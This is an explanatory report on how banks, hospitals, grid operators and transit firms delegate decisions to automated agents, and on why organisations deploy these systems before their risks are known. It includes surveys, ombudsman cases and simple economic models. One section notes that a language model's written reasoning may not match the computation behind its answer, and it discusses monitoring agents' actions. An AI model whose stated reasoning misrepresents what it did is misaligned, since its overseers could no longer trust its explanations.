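# Delegating decisions to automated agents in finance, health, energy and transit: pressures, failures and prior risk assessment

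## What it means to delegate a decision to an automated agent

Delegating a decision to an automated agent means giving software the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. The software takes in information, chooses an action, and carries it out or triggers it. Relays have protected power lines for most of a century by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Newer systems learn from past data how to score a loan application or read a scan. Most recently, companies have begun to connect language models, the software behind chatbots, to databases, email and payment systems, so that the models can take actions as well as answer questions. Banks, hospitals, insurers, grid operators and transport companies use all of these, often side by side.

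A small card payment shows how a bank can delegate a decision to an automated system. A customer of Halifax, a British bank, had made a recurring payment of around £5 every month for many months. When the amount rose to about £5.50, the bank's automated fraud prevention system flagged the payment, Halifax restricted the account, and a text message asked the customer whether the payment was genuine. His disability makes dealing with this kind of check hard, and he feared that the text was itself a scam, but he confirmed the payment and the bank lifted the restriction. He complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. In *DRN-5785219*, a 2025 decision, the ombudsman accepted that banks have a duty to run such systems, but found that none of the fifteen grounds for blocking in Halifax's terms fitted the case. He called the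 system over-zealous and awarded the customer £100. His account mentions no employee who looked at the payment before the block.

### Four stages and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed dividing such a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At Halifax the system acquired the amount and the payment history, analysed how far the new payment departed from the pattern, chose to block the payment, and blocked it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital monitor might collect and analyse a patient's readings but leave a nurse to choose an action and carry it out.

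The line between analysis and choice is easy to blur, because a number can look like a verdict. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws it with an insurance example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making): a risk score is profiling, and setting the premium from that score is the decision. The same line runs through a fraud system. Suppose the analysis yields a probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. Let *L* be the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through and *c* the cost of stopping a genuine one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

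*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If the bank sets *c* at £1, for illustration, it should block a £5.50 payment when *p* is above about 15%, and a £500 payment when *p* is above about 0.2%. Real systems have reason to use different cut-offs, since thieves often test a stolen card with a small sum, which makes the true *L* much larger than the payment. The analysis still supplies *p*, and somebody at the bank still fixes the cut-off, and with it an implied value for *c*, long before any particular payment arrives. That person has decided how to trade one kind of error against the other, but nobody has decided whether to block this customer's £5.50 payment.

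A system's level of automation is how much of a task it does alone. The usual scale has ten levels and dates from the 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduced it in a design standard, *Automation* (2003), and the version below is slightly shortened.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Acts alone, with no human intervention |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the user only if the system judges it necessary |
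| 8 | Acts, then informs the user only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts once the user approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 1 | Offers no assistance |

In health care, software that proposes a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, which a clinician then accepts or changes, is at level 4. Britain's railways have a level 6 system that involves no machine learning. A horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches a restrictive signal, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. The Halifax block looks like level 7. Relays on the electricity grid also follow a fixed rule, disconnecting blocks of customers when the frequency falls below a set value. They act without approval, and how much the control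 room learns about it depends on the telemetry, so they belong somewhere between levels 7 and 10.

The Halifax case does not fit the scale neatly, because the "user" whom the system informs is meant to be the person supervising it. Halifax's text went to the customer, who had authority over his own payment but not over the fraud system. For the bank's staff, the level may have been 8 or higher. The scale also does not measure how much the agent controls. Software allowed to refuse £50 without asking can be at the same level as software allowed to move £50 million.

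### Rules, learned predictors and language-model agents

A fixed-rule system takes in a few named quantities and produces the action its designers specified for each combination. An engineer can check it by reading the rule and testing it on either side of the threshold. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that such a system may make no decision of its own. A shop that settles in advance which cards it accepts has made the decision, and the terminal applies it. That seems right, but the relay and the train brake still count as delegation, because they have authority to carry out the decision when the engineer who made it is not there to reconsider.

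A learned predictor takes in many features of a case and produces a score or a category, using a formula that a training procedure fitted to past cases. Reading the formula rarely helps, so the practical check is to run the model on cases with known answers and count the errors. This gives an error rate but little information about any single output. When NatWest, another British bank, blocked a customer's payment for two CDs, he asked why and staff could not give specifics. The ombudsman in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5630628* (2025) found this understandable, since the block rested on analysis of vast numbers of transactions, and also accepted the bank's worry that an explanation would help fraudsters. Error counts also become outdated, because they are evidence only about the version tested. In a separate Halifax dispute, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5529390* (2025),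 the ombudsman noted that banks update their fraud systems constantly as threats change.

An agentic AI system is an automated agent, built on a language model, that plans several steps and uses tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) characterises any agent by its environment and the actions it can take there, and for agentic AI both can be very wide. The system's inputs are instructions, documents, web pages and the results of its own earlier steps, and its output is a sequence of actions. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) describes three generations of financial automation (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) that differ mainly in the scope of what they automate, more than in the sophistication of the model. Earlier systems took over one rule or one prediction, while an agent can take over a workflow. Gong divides a financial agent into four layers (data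 perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control), which closely resemble the four stages described in 2000, so the older analysis still applies reasonably well.

Checking is harder here because there may be many acceptable ways to do a task and many bad ones. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process, meaning the intermediate steps and the resources the agent uses. Monitoring the process takes more work, but they consider it essential for long or critical tasks. A known weakness is that a language model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer. A log of the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the payments it sent, is therefore stronger evidence than its own explanation.

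The three kinds often work together. An agent that handles disputed payments might read the customer's message, look up a learned fraud score and issue a refund only if the amount is below a fixed limit. Each part needs its own kind of check, and so does the combination.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when the system needs that person's approval for each action, and "on the loop" when the person watches the system act and can intervene. On the ten-level scale, in the loop is level 5 and on the loop is level 6, or level 7 if someone can still stop or undo the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* applies the same distinction to language-model agents. Its five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and the last two correspond roughly to in and on the loop.

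Neither phrase guarantees that the person does anything useful. The ICO's draft guidance sets a stricter standard, "meaningful human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. They must do this for every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks do not qualify, and neither does having designed the system. The ICO gives the example of a personnel manager who reviews the records from an automated clocking-in system and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness. A fraud team that watches a dashboard of blocked payments is on the loop, but by this standard most of the blocks probably have no meaningful human involvement. The evidence on how well people catch errors, even when they review each case, is not encouraging.

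Sometimes there is no time for either arrangement. A train driver can press a button within a few seconds, but a relay trips in a fraction of a second, before a control room can review it. Guidance from the University of York addresses systems that people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override. People control such a system by deciding to let it operate, and they need to be confident that it is safe before they decide. The guidance separates systems that become safe when switched off from those that must keep running. A train can usually stop, for example, while a ventilator has to keep working.

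### What the delegator hands over

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts and passing them on. It also assigns authority (the right to act) and responsibility (the duty to see the task done), and so brings in accountability (having to answer for the result). The older scales leave this out. Different parties can hold each of these. Halifax gave its fraud system the authority to stop a payment, but Halifax itself answered to the ombudsman and paid the £100. Software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so some person or company has to be accountable, and the practical difficulty is settling which.

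Liability is harder to assign when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent passes an insurance query to a vendor's agent, which passes part of it to a third party's agent. The hospital has no contract with the third party and may not know it exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts, so that the hospital holds the vendor liable and the vendor seeks recourse from its own supplier. For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent can take on liability only if some firm agrees to bear it. They also warn against what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation places a person in the chain to absorb the blame for an outcome they have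 no real control over. A clinician who must sign off more automated recommendations than anyone could read would be in that position.

Much of the rest of their framework assumes an open market in which agents bid for tasks, post bonds and carry reputations from job to job. A fraud system inside a single bank needs little of that. Their list of eleven task characteristics applies more widely, and three of these are the most directly relevant to how much an organisation can safely delegate.

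### Reversibility, verifiability and stakes

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of an action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and would put tighter limits on any agent that can execute a trade or delete a database. The relevant effects can lie outside the system, however. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5679244* (2025), the bank first direct blocked a payment for groceries in the early hours of the morning. When the customer woke she rang the bank, which reinstated her card within minutes. The delivery had gone, there were no other slots that day, and she had to drive to the shops while ill. In the bank's records this was a fully reversible action. (The ombudsman found no fault with the bank.)

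Verifiability is how easily someone can establish that the result was right. Tests can check a piece of code with little effort, while open-ended research takes a lot of effort to judge. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator keep splitting a task until each part has a suitable check. A bank usually discovers that it wrongly blocked a payment as soon as the customer answers its text, but it may never discover that it wrongly refused a loan, because it does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Other things being equal, the loan decision is more dangerous to delegate, even if the model behind it is just as accurate.

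Stakes are how bad a wrong decision would be, and they depend on the person as well as the action. The Halifax ombudsman found that the customer's disability made the effect of the block worse. The ICO says more generally that decisions that matter little to most people can be significant for those at risk. It wants organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

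Tomašev and colleagues use these characteristics to decide what permissions an agent should have. An agent doing routine, reversible work can hold standing permission. In high-stakes domains such as health care and critical infrastructure, it should get access only when it needs it and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. People who receive too many approval requests, however, start to grant them without checking. In 2003 the FAA took a stricter position, that automation should do no more than suggest an option (level 4) where uncertainty and risk are greater. The level of automation can't be decided by the stakes alone. The load-shedding relay cuts off thousands of homes without waiting for approval because there is very little uncertainty about what to do when grid frequency collapses, and waiting for a person would risk a wider blackout. The harder cases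 are those in which the stakes are high and nobody can specify the right action in advance, which are also the cases where a learned model or a language-model agent has the most to offer.

### Hazard, risk and failure

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a fraud system's ability to stop a genuine payment. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. A failure occurs when a system does not do what its designers intended.

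An automated decision can cause harm without any failure, so a search for failures alone can miss the harm. In late 2025 the British bank TSB repeatedly declined a customer's online card payments although he had entered his passcode correctly. He had to use another payment service for two purchases and open an account with the retailer for a third, though he wanted to do neither. The blocks later stopped. The investigator who first took the case inferred that TSB had fixed a fault, and proposed £150 in compensation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6278125* (2026), the ombudsman saw confidential evidence about the bank's background checks and concluded that they had worked as intended throughout, so the customer received nothing.

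## Which decisions have been delegated in finance, health, energy and transit

Blocking a suspicious card payment, as Halifax's system did, is one of the most fully delegated decisions in banking. Most AI in banks, hospitals, control rooms and vehicles only drafts, scores or forecasts, and a person then decides what to do.

### Finance

Fraud checks run without human approval because a card payment has to clear in seconds. Banks and payment companies of many sizes use machine-learning models to check payments in real time, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial authorities.

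One large international bank in the report uses an agentic AI system to help write its fraud rules. The bank's models already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The agent looks for new scam patterns, assesses how serious they are and drafts rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. There was no control group, so some of the fall may come from other defences or a change in criminals' behaviour. The rule-writing is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, and the blocks that follow are at a higher level.

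In credit, the degree of delegation depends on the kind of loan. Several banks have built models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, and requests for higher limits. These models often use information missing from standard credit files, such as cash flow. In all of the Financial Stability Board's examples of small-business lending, the software only advises. A medium-sized bank uses generative AI to extract figures from an applicant's documents and write a preliminary proposal for the credit officer. This cut the time for a proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The data extraction is just over 80% accurate, which is a good reason to keep the credit officer involved.

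A large regional bank uses machine learning to warn staff about business borrowers whose cash flow is deteriorating. In 2022 the model gave at least three months' warning of repayment trouble on over 95% of the loans that went bad, and over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the system works. The first means little without the number of false alarms, because a model that flagged every borrower would catch every bad loan. The second includes some borrowers who would have recovered without help.

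Traders have used automation for decades, and the report lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI. It finds little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare order instructions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* article from November that said JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. People at these firms probably choose what to buy or sell and let software work out how, since an ordinary execution algorithm may split one large order into hundreds of small ones, and a person could hardly approve each of them.

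Software that can stop payments is common, but the kind that can start them is mostly still being tested. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that its testing programmes included several pilots in which AI agents make payments, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

### What the finance surveys count

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) is the widest survey of AI agents in finance. It covered 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, including 203 fintechs (technology-based newcomers) and 149 traditional institutions. Of these firms, 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% further along. Reuters reported the 52% figure alongside the Financial Stability Board's warnings about autonomous AI in a June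 article carried by TechCentral (2026). Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and more than a third had fewer than 50 employees. The survey also put adoption at 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, again counting pilots, but none of its figures shows whether the software acts alone.

A newer British survey does ask about autonomy. The Bank of England and the FCA published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October, with responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire that covered agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results for those 105:

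| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents of some kind | 80% |
| Agents that support a human decision | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents help with office work and coding, and 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to in the coming year.

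This 2% is not directly comparable with the 2% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), in which firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases across all kinds of AI, including fraud models, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. A bank whose fraud model blocks thousands of payments a day without human oversight could therefore truthfully report that it has no broadly autonomous agents. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) uses the 2024 result to argue that finance is becoming more automated without becoming unsupervised. That may well be right, but the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

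Other surveys suggest much more delegation. CIO Dive reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. If "autonomy" includes any action that an agent takes within set rules, this result is not so far from the British 46%. Of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft, which sell such systems, were partners in that survey, and buyers' forecasts are weak evidence of what they will eventually trust a technology to do.

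### Health

Most medical AI advises a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Roughly three quarters of them are for radiology. The list doesn't show how many hospitals use each device. Using an American Hospital Association survey, the federal health-IT office reported that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US had predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. These models estimate risks such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate, and the figure doesn't separate models that advise from models that act.

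In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, software decided whether a mammogram needed a second radiologist. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read every scan, and a second read only those that the software scored 10 on a risk scale of 1 to 10. A 2025 report on about 106,000 women found that the reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group than in the standard group and that radiologists detected 29% more cancers. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, but a 2026 follow-up found that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group than with two readers.

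In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The software examines photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. In the manufacturer's trial of 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the rest. Stroke triage software has a narrower role. When it detects a possible blocked artery on a scan, it alerts a specialist directly. This changes who looks at the scan first, but a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

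Health insurers delegate approvals to software more readily than refusals. In the United States many treatments need prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement to pay before treatment begins. Software can approve requests that meet the insurer's criteria and pass the rest to a clinician. In June 2025 the large American insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time by 2027, while keeping clinical review for refusals on medical grounds. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal programme for older people, began testing a similar arrangement in six states, in which technology companies screen requests for selected services and a clinician must review any refusal. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners found in 2025 that 84% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning, but this figure covers use for any purpose. Having a clinician review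 refusals is sensible, provided that the clinician properly examines the request, because a wrongful refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money.

In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot with Doctronic, a start-up, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients must be in Utah and already have a prescription from a clinician. The system checks the prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they are issued, and after that the system can renew drugs in that class without prior review. On the ten-level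 scale, each class starts at level 5 and moves to level 7 or above.

Doctronic supported its application with its own comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. But urgent-care patients arrive with a complaint, and the danger in renewing a prescription is that a patient may feel well while their kidneys are beginning to fail. A renewal appointment is one of the few occasions on which a doctor might notice. The 250 reviewed renewals are more relevant evidence, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare error. If 1 in 500 renewals were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about 61%.

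### Energy

Grid operators use learned models mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Forecasting counts as analysis in the four-stage scheme, and staff or other software choose the action. In 2019 Google and DeepMind said that machine-learning forecasts made 36 hours ahead had raised the value of the output from 700 megawatts of wind farms by roughly 20%, compared with making no advance delivery commitments. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned weather model operationally beside its physics-based one, and reported that the new model was up to 20% better on some measures. Those forecasts are used to plan wind and solar output across Europe.

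Battery bidding is live control. A grid battery makes money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and prices in Australia's main electricity market change every five minutes. Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices and submits bids for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia within limits that the owner sets. The market operator's software, which solves an optimisation problem and does not learn, then decides which bids to accept and sends out the instructions. The US Energy Information Administration counted more than 26 gigawatts of large batteries in the US at the end of 2024. Software like Autobidder could control these batteries, but the count does not show how many it already controls.

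Cooling is the clearest case of software moving from advising operators to acting on its own. In 2016 DeepMind's models recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres, and operators applied them. By 2018 the software was applying its own settings every five minutes. The local control system imposed safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. In a later experiment, published in 2022, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane found that a learned controller saved 9% and 13% at two commercial sites compared with the existing rule-based controller. The later figures are the better guide for ordinary buildings, since Google's data centres have unusually good sensors and engineers.

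New language-model tools in transmission control rooms are at the pilot stage. In 2025, California's grid operator announced one that reads and summarises reports about equipment outages, which engineers had done by searching the documents. It does not open or close switches. Most of the devices that act alone on the grid are fixed-rule relays.

### Transit

Driverless metros are the oldest large delegation of control in passenger transport, and they use very little machine learning. The signalling system tracks each train, calculates how far it can safely go and controls its speed, while other software opens the doors and handles departures. Staff in a control centre watch and can intervene. The International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in 2018, with 1,026 kilometres of track. The total has grown considerably since then. Riyadh alone opened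 a driverless network of 176 kilometres in 2024 and 2025. Paris finished converting its Line 1 in 2012, having kept it open to passengers during the work. Its operator reported that the shortest interval between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85, which in principle allows 42 trains an hour instead of 34.

Metros can run this way because engineers control nearly everything the train will meet. The track is closed to traffic, and many lines have platform doors to keep people off it. Robotaxis work on public streets, where they have to recognise cyclists, roadworks and a police officer's hand signals, and they depend heavily on learned models. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody at the wheel. Throughout each ride, the software makes choices that could injure someone,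 and no person approves them. When a car meets a situation it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote employee, but the software keeps control of the driving.

Driver assistance is far more widespread and has much less authority. Lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control steer and adjust speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Automatic emergency braking first warns the driver, then briefly takes over if the driver does not brake. Its reduction in crashes is among the best-measured benefits of automation in the four sectors. In 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator reported that the system had cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023.

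### Is full delegation still rare?

Whether organisations rarely delegate consequential decisions completely, as this evidence is commonly summarised, depends on what is counted. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems. One is a fraud filter that checks a million payments a day without human review, and staff use each of the other 49 about 200 times a day. Only 2% of the bank's systems are autonomous, but that one system makes about 99% of the automated judgements. Counting firms has a similar problem. In the British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those the firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A change at one of those ten could therefore matter more than changes at dozens of the others.

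The claim holds up better for language-model agents, although one recent survey points the other way. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published in December, covers 1,754 business and government leaders. Of these, 41% said that their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% gave initiating financial transactions as an example. EY is a consultancy that advises on such systems, and its survey covers many industries. Some leaders may also have said yes because of a single agent with a minor task, such as reordering stationery. Even so, 21% is more than double the highest figure that British financial firms gave for trades, payments or customer outcomes, even though their figure included planned uses. Regulated firms may be more cautious than others.

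Software already acts alone on decisions that can leave someone without money, stop a train or injure a pedestrian, and for automation in general this is not rare. In nearly all of these cases, the designers fixed a short list of permitted actions in advance, such as block or allow, renew or refer, and brake or continue, and provided a fallback for when the software is unsure or a person objects. Robotaxis fit this description least well, because they drive on open streets and a collision cannot be reversed. They also operate at a scale that is hard to describe as rare.

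The levels below are approximate placements on the ten-level scale, on which software needs no approval from level 6 upwards.

| Sector | Task | Level of automation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Blocking suspected card fraud | 7 or above | Wide use in real time (Financial Stability Board) |
| Finance | Writing new fraud rules | 5 | One bank; losses down over 20%, no control group (Financial Stability Board) |
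| Finance | Card and car-loan applications | Up to 7 | Models at several banks approve or decline (Financial Stability Board) |
| Finance | Small-business lending | 4 | Proposals in 15 minutes at one bank (Financial Stability Board) |
| Finance | Trades, payments or customer outcomes by AI agents | Varies; few deployments | At most 9% of 105 UK firms for any of these, plans included (DIGIT) |
| Health | Reading mammograms | 4 | Randomised trial in Sweden; workload down 44% |
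| Health | Diabetic eye screening | 7 | FDA authorisation in 2018; manufacturer's trial of 900 patients |
| Health | Prior authorisation | Up to 7 for approvals, 4 for refusals | Insurers' 2025 pledge; Medicare trial in six states |
| Health | Renewing prescriptions in Utah | 5, then 7 or above | State pilot from January 2026; company's own accuracy figure |
| Energy | Forecasting demand, wind and sun | Analysis only | In operational use; gains reported by developers |
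| Energy | Battery bidding | 7 or above | Live in South Australia |
| Energy | Cooling control | 7 or above | Live; savings of 9% and 13% in the 2022 experiment |
| Energy | Summarising outage reports | Analysis only | Pilot in California, 2025 |
| Transit | Driverless metros (fixed rules) | 7 or above | 64 lines in 42 cities in 2018; more since |
| Transit | Robotaxis | 7 or above | Over 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026, by Waymo's count |
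| Transit | Automatic emergency braking | 6 | Front-to-rear crashes down 52% in 2021–2023 models |

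## Why organisations delegate before the risks are known

An organisation considering whether to delegate a decision can usually use its own accounts to estimate the savings. The harm is much harder to estimate, because serious failures are rare and much of the damage falls on people outside the organisation.

### The pressures to delegate

Labour cost is the easiest pressure to quantify. If an insurer's reviewer costs $60 an hour and handles four treatment requests in that time, each request costs $15. Software that handles a request for 50 cents would save the insurer $14.5 million a year on a million requests. Measuring how often the software wrongly refuses treatment takes much longer than calculating this saving, because someone has to establish which refusals were wrong.

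Speed can benefit the customer as well as the organisation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, asked private insurers about their experience before it brought software into its own approval process. CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) records that some insurers reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear coverage criteria. This helps patients waiting for treatment, though the insurers were describing their own systems, and the fastest results were for approvals.

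Software also makes it affordable to take decisions that nobody took before. If a check costs $15, checking a $40 claim is worthwhile only when more than 37.5% of such claims are improper. At 50 cents a check, the threshold falls to 1.25%, and the insurer may as well check every claim. But if the program applies a rule incorrectly, it gets every case wrong until someone notices, rather than just the cases one reviewer would have handled.

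Staff shortages can make hospitals more willing to delegate to software. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists put the country's shortfall of radiologists at 29% in its 2024 census. When a hospital cannot fill its posts, the alternative to the software is a longer queue, so it may reasonably accept a system that it would reject if it had enough radiologists. The shortage also makes the lighter workload in the Swedish breast-screening trial more attractive.

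Competition also pushes organisations to delegate early. The Financial Stability Board lists competitive position among the reasons financial firms adopt AI, along with efficiency and better risk management. It also cites cheaper computing, more data and the spread of foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies build on. When any bank can rent much the same model, a bank that waits has little reason to expect its rivals to wait too.

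### A rule for when a firm deploys

These pressures can be put into a simple rule. Let *G* be the firm's yearly gain from a system, *p* the yearly chance of a serious failure, *H* the total harm if one happens, and *s* the share of that harm that the firm itself bears. A firm that cares only about its own expected profit deploys when

*G* > *s* × *p* × *H*.

Society gains only when

*G* > *p* × *H*.

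A hypothetical system saves a firm £10 million a year but has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that does £1 billion of harm. If the firm bears 30% of the harm, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.02 × £1 billion, or £6 million a year, so it deploys the system and expects to gain £4 million. The total expected harm is £20 million a year, which leaves society £10 million worse off on average. The £14 million of expected harm that the firm doesn't bear is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

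Even a careful firm that estimates *p* perfectly may deploy a system that does more harm than good. With these figures, society loses whenever *p* is above 1%, but the firm gains until *p* reaches about 3.3%. If the firm bore at least half of the harm at *p* = 2%, it would have no reason to deploy the system.

The share *s* also tends to be smallest for the worst failures. A company with £200 million in assets can bear at most a fifth of a £1 billion loss and a fiftieth of a £10 billion loss. Liability law can raise *s*, but only up to the limit set by the company's assets.

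For simplicity, the rule treats *G* as the whole benefit, although customers may also benefit and part of the firm's gain may be money taken from somebody else. It also counts all of *H* as new harm, which assumes that the people who made the decision before never made serious mistakes.

### Why the savings appear first

The savings from a new system appear in the first year's accounts. If the system has a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance of no failure is about 90% over five years and 82% over ten, and a failure becomes more likely than not only after about 34 years. By then the manager who approved the system will usually have moved on, and may have been promoted for the savings.

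A clean record therefore provides little evidence about a rare risk. A manager might think *p* is equally likely to be 2%, at which society loses in the earlier example, or 0.5%, at which it gains. After ten years without a failure, she should still think there is about a 46% chance that *p* is 2%. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, she would need roughly 300 failure-free years.

Three hundred hospitals using the same software for one year could in principle provide the same evidence, but only if someone collected the results from all of them and the failures were independent. The failures may not be independent, because a fault in the software could affect many of the hospitals.

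When several firms make their own estimates of *p*, the firm with the lowest estimate is likely to deploy first. It is also the firm most likely to have underestimated the risk, even if the estimates are right on average. Its rivals then have to decide whether they can keep waiting.

### Two firms that would both prefer to wait

Suppose two firms of equal size, A and B, are deciding whether to adopt a risky system. A firm that adopts alone takes business worth 8 from the other. Each adopter bears an expected cost of 5 from failures. If both adopt, neither takes business from the other, but each still bears that cost. In each cell of the table, the first number is firm A's result and the second is firm B's.

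| | B waits | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| A adopts | 3, −8 | −5, −5 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by adopting and 0 by waiting. If B adopts, A gets −5 by adopting and −8 by waiting. A does better by adopting in either case, and so does B. Both therefore adopt and get −5, although both would have got 0 if neither had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning more about the risk would not change either firm's choice, since both already know how much they will lose if both adopt.

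The cost of 5 may also be only part of the harm each adopter causes. If it is the 30% share from the earlier example, each adopter causes about 16.7 in expected harm. Together, the two cause about 33 and bear 10 of it.

This result assumes that adoption creates no value and only moves customers from one firm to the other. If the system also saved each adopter 6 in real costs, both firms would gain from adopting and end at +1. The game is also played only once, whereas firms that compete year after year can watch each other and hold back as long as the other does. A regulator can also make both wait. Before calling a market a race to the bottom, one therefore has to know how much of the gain is new value and how much is taken from rivals.

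### A race for first place

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a more extreme contest, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *z* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *z* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *z*.

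Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *ze*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

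*ze*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *z* = *μ*/(*en*).

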